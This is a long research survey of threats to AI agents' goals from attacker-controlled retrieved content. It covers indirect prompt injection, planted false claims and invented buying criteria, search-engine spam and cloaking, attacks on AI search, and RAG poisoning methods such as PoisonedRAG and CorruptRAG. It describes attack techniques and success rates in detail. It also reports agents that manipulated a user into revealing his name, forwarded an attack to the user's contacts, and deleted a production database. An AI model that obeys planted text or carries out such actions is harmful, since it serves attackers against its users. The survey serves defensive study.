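# Attacker control over retrieved content as a threat to agent goal integrity

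## How retrieved text can change an agent's goal

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a search engine, a browser, an email account or a command shell. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user, including web pages, shared documents, incoming emails and product reviews. It may also read notes it saved during earlier tasks. Anyone who can write into these sources can try to change what the agent does next. In indirect prompt injection, the best-known form of the attack, the attacker places instructions in content that an agent will later fetch, and the model follows them as if they had come from the user. An attacker can also plant a false fact, or a false standard for judging options, without including any instructions.

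An agent's principals are the user who gives it a task and the operator, usually a company, that deployed it. These two parties have a right to set the agent's goal. An agent has goal integrity when it acts on the goal its principals set and nobody else can change that goal.

### The agent loop

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents are usually designed. The agent's software keeps a running text called the context, which at first holds only the operator's guidelines and a description of the available tools. The software adds the user's request and sends everything to the model, which returns either a final answer or a call to a tool. If the model calls a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the context and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model judges the task complete.

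Suppose an office manager tells an agent to find and order the best office printer for under $300. The agent plans to search for reviews, compare printers, check prices and place an order. It opens several of the search results, and the text of each page goes into its context. By the time the agent reaches the checkout, its context contains the manager's single sentence and thousands of words written by strangers, and its plan depends largely on what the strangers wrote.

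The model receives all of this as one stream. The software does mark where a tool's result begins and ends, with tags, brackets or quotation marks, but nothing forces the model to respect the marks. Conventional software keeps code and data apart, and Choi and colleagues trace indirect prompt injection to the lack of any such enforced boundary in an agent's context. In simplified form, they describe a successful injection of instructions like this:

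LLM(I, D + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, D)

I stands for the principals' instructions, D for the data the agent has gathered, and A for the attacker's text. The attacker can write only into the data (left side). The attack succeeds when the model produces nearly the same output as it would if the attacker's text were in the instructions (right side).

In injection attacks on older software, the attacker has to reproduce the program's punctuation exactly, because a parser follows fixed rules. But Choi and colleagues found that language models treated even malformed or neutralised punctuation as a real boundary, so neutralising punctuation, the standard fix for databases and web pages, does not carry over.

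Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced and named indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that malicious prompts came from the model's user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model with a search tool also takes in prompts from strangers, so retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They tested attacks on mock assistants they had built with search, email and memory tools, and on Microsoft's Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. In one demonstration, an assistant copied the attacker's text into its long-term memory and fell under the attacker's control again when it read that memory in a new session. In another, an email assistant forwarded the attack to the user's contacts.

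These demonstrations did not include success rates, and some of the attacks worked poorly. The attack on code completion, for example, was much less effective inside larger programs. The demonstrations still bear directly on goals, because the attacker often needed to state only an aim and the model worked out the steps. When instructed to persuade a user to reveal his name, Bing Chat started a conversation about his job and asked whether he wrote under a pen name.

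### What goal integrity covers

The second half of the definition is more demanding than the first. An agent may pursue the right goal and still lack goal integrity, because an attacker could have changed the goal but did not try. A clean record in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of goal integrity.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and talks the model into a task that its developer or operator has forbidden. The user is entitled to set goals for the agent, though not that one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) puts misuse by the user and indirect prompt injection in separate risk categories. The two attacks can use similar wording. Greshake and colleagues reported that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but that the model complied when similar text reached it through a web page.

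An agent's goals can also drift without an attacker. When a context grows too long, the agent's software may replace its older parts with a summary. Li and colleagues describe how a summary can silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", so the agent continues without that constraint. To an observer, this may look just like a hijack, but screening incoming text for attacks would not prevent it.

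A model can also make factual errors without an attacker. It may invent a reference, or rely on a page whose prices are out of date. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such failures in its threat model as a level with no adversary, on the grounds that they cause the same harm as attacks and share defences with them. That is reasonable up to a point, but accidental errors tend to push in different directions, while the errors an attacker plants all push towards the same purchase or conclusion, and the attacker can rewrite them when they stop working.

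### Instructions, claims and criteria

Now suppose that a seller wants the manager's agent to buy his own printer, an inferior model that costs $280. He has three routes.

An attacker who sells printers can plant an instruction on his product page that tells AI assistants to buy his printer. This works only if the model gives the instruction the same authority as one from a principal. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: full redirection to an unrelated task, partial deviation during the task, and extra actions alongside it. *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, has examples of the last two. In one, a promotional message in a product description led an agent to order two sets of temporary tattoos when the user had asked for one. In another, the agent answered an email as requested but also sent the meeting time to a number the attacker controlled.

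An attacker who sells printers might plant a false claim on his web page, such as that his printer came first in an independent durability test, or that the maker of a rival printer has recalled it. The text contains no instructions, and the model can correctly recognise it as a claim from a web page but still be misled by believing it.

The attacker can also plant a criterion. He publishes a buying guide that agrees with the mainstream reviews, except that it says buyers overlook "humidity tolerance", a measure he has made up, and claims this measure predicts satisfaction better than anything on the specification sheet. A separate page reports test results in which his printer leads on humidity tolerance. The guide doesn't need to mention his printer. Luo and colleagues tested an attack of this design, which they call agenda seeding.

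### A false claim that leaves the goal alone

The planted claim does not fit neatly into the definition of goal integrity. Suppose the agent believes the durability result and orders the seller's printer. The goal in its context still reads "best office printer for under $300", but the seller gets the money, just as if the agent had obeyed an instruction to buy that printer.

One could answer that the goal did change, because at the checkout the agent was acting on a narrower goal, "order this printer", which the seller had chosen. Choi and colleagues set a standard that lends this answer support, namely that an agent's actions should stay consistent with the user's intentions whatever the external content. But honest pages change narrower goals too, and an agent could not shop if no web page could influence its subgoals. The manager sent the agent to the web so that content such as a truthful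 review could steer it to a better printer.

It seems more exact to say that the agent kept its goal but relied on false evidence. Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction when they list "integrity of evidence and conclusions" separately from "control-flow integrity", the requirement that planning and tool calls follow the user's intent. On this view, even guaranteed goal integrity would not protect the manager's money, because a defence can stop every planted instruction and leave the seller's false test result untouched.

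Choi and colleagues study a more aggressive relative of the planted claim. Some of an agent's data comes from the tool itself and deserves trust, such as the sender's address that an email service attaches to a message. Other data, such as the body of the message, is whatever the sender typed. An attacker can format part of the body so that the model takes it for a second email from a trusted colleague. With T for the trusted data and U for the untrusted:

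LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

The agent still performs the user's task, but it uses the attacker's data, and the model is wrong about where the text came from. The seller's durability claim can influence the agent even when the model knows the seller wrote it, so correct source labels are less likely to catch it.

The planted criterion, by contrast, affects the manager's goal. She left the meaning of "best" open, so whoever supplies the standard completes the goal. An honest reviewer who recommends comparing the cost per page does this too. The difference is whether the principal, on learning who wrote the text and why, would still want the agent to act on it. The manager would probably keep cost per page and reject humidity tolerance, so the seller has changed her goal. But the agent seldom knows who wrote a page or why.

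### How OWASP names the threat

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The first entry is Agent Goal Hijack. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) explains that in this attack, text hidden in emails, PDFs, retrieved documents or the output of other agents steers an agent "toward someone else's objectives". The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack in which a hidden prompt made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data.

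False claims fit better under the sixth entry, Memory and Context Poisoning, which covers false knowledge planted in an agent's memory, document stores or context. No entry mentions the planted criterion. The tenth, Rogue Agents, covers some cases without an attacker. Sotiropoulos's example is a Replit coding agent that set itself a maintenance task and deleted a production database.

The other list, OWASP (2026)'s *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, came out in August and covers language-model software in general. Practitioners voted prompt injection into first place. The list's definition includes a user's own input, so jailbreaks and indirect attacks share an entry. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because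 security teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found little use for the technique, and the ranking doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### From a planted page to a completed order

For the seller to profit, the agent has to fetch his text, take it up, and then carry out the purchase. This gives a simple chain:

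chance of harm = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, given retrieved) × P(action completed, given adopted)

"Adopted" means the text has entered the agent's plan or its reasons for choosing an action. The first two factors appear in earlier research on systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. Luo and colleagues credit the PoisonedRAG attack with the idea that a poisoned text must be retrieved and the model must then base its answer on it. Agents add the third factor because a model can accept an attacker's text and still fail to complete the task.

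The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the chain works for the printer.

| Route | Retrieved | Adopted, given retrieved | Order placed, given adopted | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| Planted claim | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.8% |
| Planted criterion | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.0% |

In this example, the instruction fails mostly at adoption, because the developer has trained the model to ignore instructions in web pages. When the agent does adopt it, the manager's approval step stops half of the purchases, since a purchase without a comparison looks odd. Other reviews contradict the false claim, but an agent that believes it has little reason to hesitate, and the purchase looks like the task the manager set. Nothing on the web contradicts the invented criterion, so the agent adopts it easily. It then weighs humidity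 tolerance against price and print quality, and usually buys a different product.

Small percentages can still pay. If 10,000 offices give their agents the same task, a 0.5% chance brings the seller about 50 orders.

The chain also helps explain why experiments report different attack success rates. A researcher who pastes the attack straight into the model's context sets the first factor, the chance of retrieval, to 1, so she will report a much higher rate than a colleague whose attack must compete for a place in the search results. Both rates may be correct. Defences also act on different factors. Filtering sources lowers the chance of retrieval, and separating planning from reading lowers the chance of adoption. OWASP's main advice, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, is to assume that the model will eventually be fooled and to limit what it may do, which lowers the chance of completion.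 If the factors stay independent, halving any one of them halves the harm, but an attacker who sees one factor fall will work on the others.

### How much access the attacker has

The chance of retrieval depends most on where the attacker can write. Luo and colleagues grade attackers of web research agents by their access. The most common assumption is that the attacker can publish his own pages but cannot control search rankings and does not know what the agent will search for. A better-placed attacker edits a page that agents already fetch often, such as a forum thread, a wiki article or a set of reviews, and so benefits from its ranking and reputation. An even better-placed attacker controls slots in the search results through advertisements, a compromised search proxy or a malicious search tool.

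In the printer example, moving the seller's text from his own site to a popular forum thread might raise the chance of retrieval from 0.20 to 0.60. That would triple every figure in the last column, to 1.5% for the instruction, 5.4% for the claim and 9% for the criterion. A guaranteed slot in the results would raise them to 2.5%, 9% and 15%, with the same text and model.

Greshake and colleagues distinguished passive delivery, in which attackers wait for a search to find their page, from active delivery, in which they send the text to the victim, for instance by email. An assistant that reads every incoming message will retrieve the attacker's text almost every time.

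Published research mostly studies the attacker with the least access. Luo and colleagues classified 34 studies of search agents, research agents and related systems. Of these, 23 assume an attacker who publishes his own pages, three consider edits to existing pages, and two consider control of slots in the search results. None covers an attacker who has taken over the search service or another part of the agent's supply chain.

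## The record of search engine manipulation

Website owners were writing for machines long before anyone built an AI agent. Search engines download pages with programs called crawlers and rank them for each query. A high rank brings visitors and money, so site owners began to write for the ranking program as well as for their readers. Much of this work, known as search engine optimization (SEO), is harmless or even useful, such as giving a page a clear title. People were calling the harmful kind spamdexing by 1996.

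Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked with specialists at a major search company on *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), an early catalogue of manipulation techniques. They define spamming as any deliberate action meant to win a page more relevance or importance than its true value justifies. Some techniques raise a page's rank, and others hide the manipulation from human visitors.

### Keyword stuffing and hidden text

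Early engines judged relevance largely by counting words. In the standard measure, TF-IDF, each query word that appears on a page adds this amount to the page's score:

TF × IDF

TF (term frequency) is the word's share of all the words on the page. IDF (inverse document frequency) is higher for words that few pages contain. In its simplest form, it is the total number of pages divided by the number that contain the word. Suppose "printer" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, and 4 pages out of 40 contain it. TF is 0.2 and IDF is 10, so the page's score, TF times IDF, is 2. If the seller adds "printer" another 30 times, TF rises to 36/60 = 0.6 and the score triples to 6.

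Repeated keywords look odd to readers, so spammers hid them by printing them in the same colour as the background. Others pasted entire dictionaries into a page to match rare queries, or scattered keywords through copied news articles to get past filters that detected plain repetition. Search engines responded by giving less weight to the fields that spammers abused most. The colour trick is still used, although the engines it was made for are gone. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that white-on-white text has appeared in a US court filing.

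### PageRank and link farms

Google's founders wanted a signal that a page's author could not simply type. Their PageRank algorithm treats a link as a vote, and a vote counts for more when it comes from a page with a high score of its own. The score of a page p is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages on the web. The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q, so q's score is split among the pages it links to. The constant d is usually 0.85. PR(p) is the share of time a reader would spend on p if she followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page.

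In an example web of four pages, two sites belong to a dishonest printer seller, and the other two are a review site and a rival printer maker. At first, the review site and the rival link to each other, and both of the seller's sites link to the review site. No page links to the seller's sites, so each gets only the minimum score of 0.15/4. The seller then makes his two sites link only to each other, forming a very small link farm. Finally, he posts a comment on the review site with a link to his main page, which splits the review site's vote between him and the rival.

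| Page | Honest links | Link farm | Link farm and one comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review site | 0.480 | 0.250 | 0.109 |
| Rival maker | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.084 |
| Seller's main page | 0.038 | 0.250 | 0.416 |
| Seller's second site | 0.038 | 0.250 | 0.391 |

The farm alone raises the seller's main page almost sevenfold, although no outsider has linked to it. Such a tiny web exaggerates the effect of a single comment, but farms do grow in power with size. If n farm pages all link to a target, and the target links back to each of them and nowhere else, the target's score is:

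PR(target) = (1 + dn)/(1 − d²) × (1 − d)/N

With PageRank's damping factor at 0.85, a farm of 100 pages gives its target about 310 times the score of a page that nobody links to. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe this layout as optimal for the spammer. Links had been a good signal partly because they were expensive to fake, but the two researchers report that large farms, prohibitively expensive a few years earlier, became very common once domain names and hosting got cheaper.

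Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* notes that text costs spammers almost nothing to produce. Some defences therefore count scarcer things, such as domain registrations or network addresses, though this only partly solves the problem. Others, such as TrustRank, start from sites that people have checked by hand.

A high PageRank score did not guarantee that a site was honest. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report three samples from 2002 and 2003 in which human inspectors judged 8.1% of 751 pages, 6.9% of 535 pages and 18% of 748 sites to be spam. In the last sample, almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest of 20 PageRank groups were spam, although inspectors looked at no more than 50 sites per group.

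### Google bombs and comment spam

Engines also treated the clickable words of a link as a description of the page it led to. In a Google bomb, many people link to the same page with the same phrase. From 2003, a search for "miserable failure" returned the official biography of President George W. Bush, which did not contain those words. Google bombs were mostly pranks, but they let outsiders change which searches returned a page they could not edit. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to defuse most of them.

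Spammers could also write on other people's pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use "accessible" for pages that someone else maintains but where a spammer can add a little text, such as blogs, guest books and wikis. A link in a comment passes some of the host's reputation to the page it links to (see the last column of the table). Google proposed a "nofollow" label that sites could attach to visitors' links so that search engines would not count them as votes. This removed one reward for comment spam, but spammers could still benefit because a forum page full of advertisements can rank in its own right.

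### Doorway pages and cloaking

A doorway page is made only to rank in search results. It holds text written for crawlers and sends human visitors to a different page as soon as it loads. In 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its results for using doorway pages. Criminals manipulated search results on a larger scale. *deSEO* (John et al., 2011) analyzes an attack that hit more than 5,000 web domains, used fake pages about trending topics, and drew over 81,000 visits.

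With cloaking, a web server sends different versions of a page to different visitors. It may check the name the visitor's software gives, the visitor's network address, or whether the visitor has been there before or came from a search engine. The server sends the crawler a harmless page full of popular search terms and sends the scam to people who click on the result.

For *Cloak and Dagger* (2011), Wang, Savage and Voelker built a crawler to measure how common cloaking, or showing search engines different content from what people see, was on Google, Yahoo and Bing. Over five months it collected more than 47 million search results. It visited each address posing as a person who had clicked on a search result, then as Google's crawler, and then as a person who had come to the site some other way. The researchers counted a page as cloaked only if the text differed between visitors, the human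 version did not match the excerpt shown in the search results, and the page's structure differed too. Of the 317 flagged Google results they checked by hand, 29 were benign.

Cloaking appeared in 9.4% of Google's top 100 results for drug searches, 7.7% of Yahoo's and 4.0% of Bing's. For trending topics, the figures in the first two months were about 1.1%, 0.8% and 0.25%. The large link farms tracked in the study showed up on Google and Yahoo but not on Bing, so attackers had probably not targeted the smaller engine, and its low figures may not reflect strong defences. Attackers also favoured longer queries, for which fewer honest sites compete. Searches suggested by Google's autocomplete returned 3.5 times as many cloaked results as the popular searches they were based on.

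Nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending topics left Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of results in general. But over 80% of the cloaked pages were still cloaking a week later. Wang and colleagues concluded that cloaking would remain worthwhile as long as getting a page ranked cost less than the page earned from about 12 hours of traffic.

### Hacked websites and the drug trade

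Sellers of unlicensed drugs combined cloaking with hacking. *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (2011), by Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, examines attackers who hacked reputable websites and added code that showed different content to different visitors. Search engine crawlers received the site's own content mixed with drug terms and links. People who clicked through from a drug search were redirected to an online pharmacy. Everyone else, including the site's owner, saw the normal page.

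Between April 2010 and February 2011, with a short break, the researchers sent 218 drug-related queries to Google every day and followed the top 64 results for each. In the first six months they gathered 137,354 different web addresses. Of these, 32% were actively redirecting visitors to pharmacies, 30% were blog or forum spam, and 1.3% were health resources. Only nine legitimate pharmacies appeared. These shares reflect heavily targeted searches, because the researchers built their query list from phrases that attackers were promoting.

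The attackers gained most from sites with good reputations. University and college (.edu) sites made up 6% of the hacked domains but 35% of the total impact, a measure that gives more weight to higher search rankings. The median infection lasted 47 days overall, 153 days on sites with a PageRank of 7 or more on Google's public scale, and 17 days on sites with a PageRank of 0. An attacker can therefore use a reputation score to find the sites most worth hacking.

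Leontiadis and colleagues also estimated that between 0.3% and 3% of visits ended in a sale, a far better return than email spam. The estimate is rough because it relies on outside figures for search volume and for traffic to 21 payment sites, and assumes that clicks were spread in proportion to the number of addresses listed.

### How attackers responded to defences

In *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, the same researchers (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) tracked Google's changes and the attackers' responses until September 2013. They found that a Google ranking update in February 2011 reduced the share of redirecting results by 2.3%, but the share rose by 15.5% between April and June. From October 2011, Google gradually stopped telling websites which search terms had brought a visitor, information that the attackers' code relied on. Redirects rose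 by another 9.9%. Google had announced the change well in advance so that honest sites could prepare, which also gave attackers time to prepare.

Redirects peaked at nearly 60% of results in late 2012 and then fell by roughly 20 percentage points. By early 2013 Firefox, Safari and Chrome had begun to withhold search terms by default, so the old redirecting code no longer worked on most visitors. Leontiadis and colleagues suggest that this change may have caused the decline, but do not claim to have shown it. In the same period, direct links to unlicensed pharmacies and spam planted on other sites became more common. The median time site owners took to clean up an infection fell from about 30 days to about 15, but the number of infections grew.

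The evidence that attackers adapt is stronger than the evidence about what stops them. In their 2011 study, Leontiadis and colleagues identified 103 intermediate sites and proposed targeting them, because taking down any one would have split the network of sellers. They expected the criminals to move to hosting companies that tolerate abuse and charge more for it, which would reduce profits. This argument is sensible, and the spread of link farms after hosting became cheap supports it, but the researchers did not carry out the takedowns.

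Attackers also seem to change only as much as they have to. For *Juice* (2013), Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a network of hacked sites that manipulated search rankings. The network was modest in size and its membership changed little, which they took as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it.

### Writing for AI search

AI search engines fetch pages and write an answer from them, so site owners now compete for space in the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues named this practice generative engine optimization in *GEO* (2023). For each of the 10,000 queries in their main experiment, they gave the language model GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results and had it write answers. They then rewrote one of the five sources in nine ways and measured how much of the answer the model attributed to it, giving more weight to text near the beginning of the answer.

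Martinez (2026) reports in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, that adding quotations raised a source's share from 19.3% to 27.2%. This relative gain of about 41% is the main basis for the often repeated claim that generative engine optimization (GEO) increases visibility by "up to 40%". Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2%, while keyword stuffing no longer worked and lowered it to 17.7%. The experiment did not strictly require the added statistics to be true, so an attacker could use the same method to promote a planted claim.

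The gains depend on the model having already received the page. Aggarwal and colleagues measured something close to adoption, but not retrieval. Martinez found no technique in the 45 studies that had a stable effect, across platforms and over time, on whether AI search engines find a page. Rewriting a page to win citations can also make it harder to retrieve. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for testing whether the gains hold outside the laboratory, by publishing rewritten product pages on the real web and observing how AI search engines rank them.

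### Preference manipulation attacks

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested openly hostile methods on the commercial AI search engines Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets, then asked the search engines for recommendations. A hidden instruction on one camera's page made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as a comparable one. When invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the attack raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

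Some of the attacks contained no instructions. In one set of tests, GPT-4 and Claude 3 chose between plugins, which are outside tools that a model can call. Mild praise in a plugin's description did not make the models more likely to choose it, but wildly exaggerated claims did. Nestaas and colleagues concluded that a successful defence against prompt injection might not stop these attacks.

An attacker could also promote a page other than his own, much as in a Google bomb. Text on one web page led Bing to cite a chosen news site and ignore its competitors in up to 25% of attempts. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page that contained the attack. The attack worked best when the attacker's page came last in the search results, whereas ordinary SEO is meant to move a page to the top.

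The researchers then let several sellers attack at once and found a form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each seller got more recommendations by attacking, whatever the others did, so even honest sellers have a commercial reason to attack. But when all of them attacked, the engines recommended every seller's product less often than when none did, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything.

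These tests mostly did not measure whether a search engine would find an attacker's page, because the researchers told the engines to search the researchers' own domain. As a partial check, they planted a claim on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well, and it affected both Bing and Perplexity in ordinary searches. The models date from early 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones.

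It is also hard to say which of these methods should count as attacks. Models tend to favour text that closely matches the user's request, and conventional SEO advice encourages site owners to match their text to likely searches. To ban only the dishonest cases, an engine would have to judge whether a product is "the best and cheapest", which again requires assessing the "true value" in Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition.

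### Cloaking aimed at agents

A website can recognise an agent in much the same way as it recognises a crawler. The agent's browser may send a distinctive name, its requests may come from a known range of network addresses, and the software that controls the browser leaves detectable traces. *A Whole New World* (2025), by Shaked Zychlinski of the software company JFrog, describes a website that uses such traces to identify agents and sends them a page that looks the same as the human version but contains hidden instructions. The paper shows that the technique is feasible, but not how many sites use it. The older practice of cloaking pages for search engines was common in some markets. *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), by Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, found cloaking in 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements checked for high-risk search terms.

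Cloaking makes it harder to investigate an attack. If the office manager opens the page that her agent relied on, she may see a harmless product description, just as the owners of hacked sites saw their normal pages. An operator could fetch every page twice, once as the agent and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the results. That doubles the traffic and raises false alarms, because legitimate sites also send different content to different visitors.

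### When the reader acts on the results

The attackers' habits apply to agents more directly than the rest of this record does, because the incentives are much the same. Attackers will probably concentrate on the most widely used systems, borrow the reputation of trusted sites, and change methods when a defence cuts into their income. An agent that searches with long, specific queries may also be easier to reach, if honest sites still compete less for those queries.

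The record is much less useful for predicting how often an attack on an agent will cause harm. A person using a search engine saw a list, chose a link, looked at the page and decided whether to pay. Even in the drug trade, where many searchers wanted what the sellers offered, the researchers estimated that at least 97% of visits ended without a sale. With an agent, the model makes most of those choices, and the person may see only the final result.

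Quick removal of malicious pages also matters more when agents read them. When Google removed a cloaked page after a day, it protected everyone who searched later, and people who had already clicked could still close the window. An agent may send a payment or a confidential file within seconds of reading the page. However, an agent can compare far more pages than a person would, and a developer who fixes a weakness in a widely used model protects all of its users at once. Until then, an attacker can expect text that works on one copy of the model to work on many others.

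## Experiments with planted documents in databases and agent memory

Besides the web, many agents search private collections such as a company's documents, a mailbox, or notes saved during earlier tasks. These collections have no network of links for estimating a source's reputation, so the software usually ranks texts by how closely their meaning matches the question. Since 2023, researchers have tested how easily an outsider's text can reach the top of this ranking, and what a language model does after receiving it.

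### How a system chooses passages

Most of the early experiments use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches the most relevant passages from a collection and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer the user's question.

To measure relevance, the software uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list often contains 768 numbers or more, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes the embeddings of all stored passages in advance. When a question q arrives, it compares the question with each passage p by cosine similarity:

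sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

To get q · p, the software multiplies each number in q by the matching number in p and adds up the results. |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers, and |p| is calculated the same way. The highest possible similarity is 1. For example, a question at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96 with a passage at (4, 3), and 0 with a passage at (4, −3).

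The software then passes on only the K passages with the highest scores. K is usually small, and most of these experiments set it to 5. A single planted text x reaches the model only if

sim(q, x) > s_K

where s_K is the Kth-highest score among the genuine passages.

Suppose K is 3 and the office manager's agent searches the company's mailbox and files before ordering a printer. The dishonest printer seller has emailed the company. The scores below are invented.

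| Passage | Similarity to the manager's question |
|---|---|
| Comparison of office printers under $300 | 0.82 |
| Review of a rival's printer | 0.78 |
| Guide to cost per page | 0.74 |
| Warranty terms for the old printer | 0.61 |
| Email about a paper delivery | 0.42 |
| Seller's email: instruction alone | 0.35 |
| Seller's email: instruction with a matching opening | 0.79 |

The third-highest genuine score is 0.74, so the seller's email has to score higher than that to be retrieved. His instruction alone scores 0.35, because it is about what AI assistants should do and hardly mentions printers. If he adds an opening that resembles the manager's question, the email scores 0.79 and ranks second. It also displaces the guide to cost per page, a genuine passage that might have counted against his printer. Raising K to 4 would bring the guide back but wouldn't remove the seller's email.

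### Corpus poisoning and PoisonedRAG

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, built passages to match many questions at once. They started with an ordinary passage and repeatedly swapped single tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the embedding model's parameters to choose swaps that would bring the passage closer, on average, to a set of training questions. They counted a success whenever at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for a new question.

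With a retriever called Contriever, a single planted passage succeeded on at least 75% of test questions. Fifty passages built from general-knowledge questions also succeeded on 94% of the questions used to search a collection of financial texts. Other retrievers were harder to attack, but 500 passages among about 2.7 million succeeded on at least half of the questions with every retriever tested.

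This attack required the embedding model's parameters, and passages built for one model almost never worked on another. Keyword search, which matches words instead of embeddings, never fetched these passages.

The passages were also mostly gibberish, so they could reach a language model without affecting its answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) reran the attack in *PoisonedRAG*. The planted text nearly always reached the model, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 1% to 3% of questions. They concluded that a planted text must meet both a retrieval condition (the system fetches it for the target question) and a generation condition (a model that reads it gives the attacker's answer).

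PoisonedRAG handles each condition with a separate piece of text. If the attacker has no access to the retriever, the first piece is the target question itself, since no other text is more similar to it. A language model writes the second piece, about 30 words supporting a false answer. The attacker then checks that a model gives the false answer when given only those words as context, and generates a new version if it doesn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

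Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions on each of three collections, which held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts, and planted five texts per question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The system fetched only five passages per question, and in the first collection 96% of them were the attacker's, so the model mostly had no genuine passage to weigh against them. The result is therefore strong evidence that attackers can easily control what a system retrieves, but weaker evidence that models are easily misled when they also have genuine passages.

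The same tests compared planted claims with planted instructions. An instruction to give the false answer worked on 62% to 93% of questions, while the false claims worked on 91% to 99%. Part of this gap arose because the system fetched the instructions less often than the claims in most collections. In the one collection where it fetched both almost equally often, the instructions worked on 93% of questions and the claims on 99%.

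### Attacks with a single document

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that an attacker can rarely plant enough texts to outnumber the genuine ones. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one text per question, which has to outweigh up to four genuine passages. The text repeats the question, dismisses the correct answer as outdated and presents the false answer as the latest finding. In a second version, a language model rewrites this text as a more natural passage. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system.

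In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) supported the false update with an invented account of how the facts had changed. In a document about printers, for example, a seller might admit that a rival's model used to lead the durability rankings, describe an invented recall, and then name several laboratories that supposedly now prefer the seller's printer. The document contains no instructions, and filters that look for them mostly miss claims of this kind.

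Both teams also reran the earlier attacks with only one planted text per question. The success rates below are the share of questions on which an attack succeeded, across all collections and models in each study.

| Attack | Tested by | Planted texts per question | Models that answered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Zou and colleagues | 5 | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 88–99% |
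| PoisonedRAG | Zhang and colleagues | 1 | Four GPT models | 52–83% |
| CorruptRAG | Zhang and colleagues | 1 | Four GPT models | 84–98% |
| PoisonedRAG | Lu and colleagues | 1 | Four small open models | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG | Lu and colleagues | 1 | Four small open models | 28–77% |
| ToxicRAG | Lu and colleagues | 1 | Four small open models | 61–91% |

The same attack had very different success rates in different studies, so the rates reflect the test as much as the attack. Lu and colleagues used a different retriever, a stricter definition of success and much smaller collections. For one set of questions, they indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, so the attacker controlled almost half of the collection. They also ran each test once and did not ensure that every attack was tested on the same questions.

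The rewritten version of CorruptRAG beat single-text PoisonedRAG for every model and collection in the study by Lu and colleagues, as it had in the original study. A text that explains away the correct answer seems more persuasive than one that only asserts a false answer. Attacks whose texts ranked higher did not always change more answers. In the smallest collection, a planted text ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG changed about two to three times as many answers, depending on the model.

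### Getting an instruction retrieved

Planted instructions are usually harder to get retrieved than planted false claims because they have little to do with the user's question, whereas a false claim about printers shares a topic with questions about printers. Many earlier tests of indirect prompt injection avoided this difficulty. In some, the user told the agent to act on the latest email, which was the attacker's. In others, the collection contained only the malicious text.

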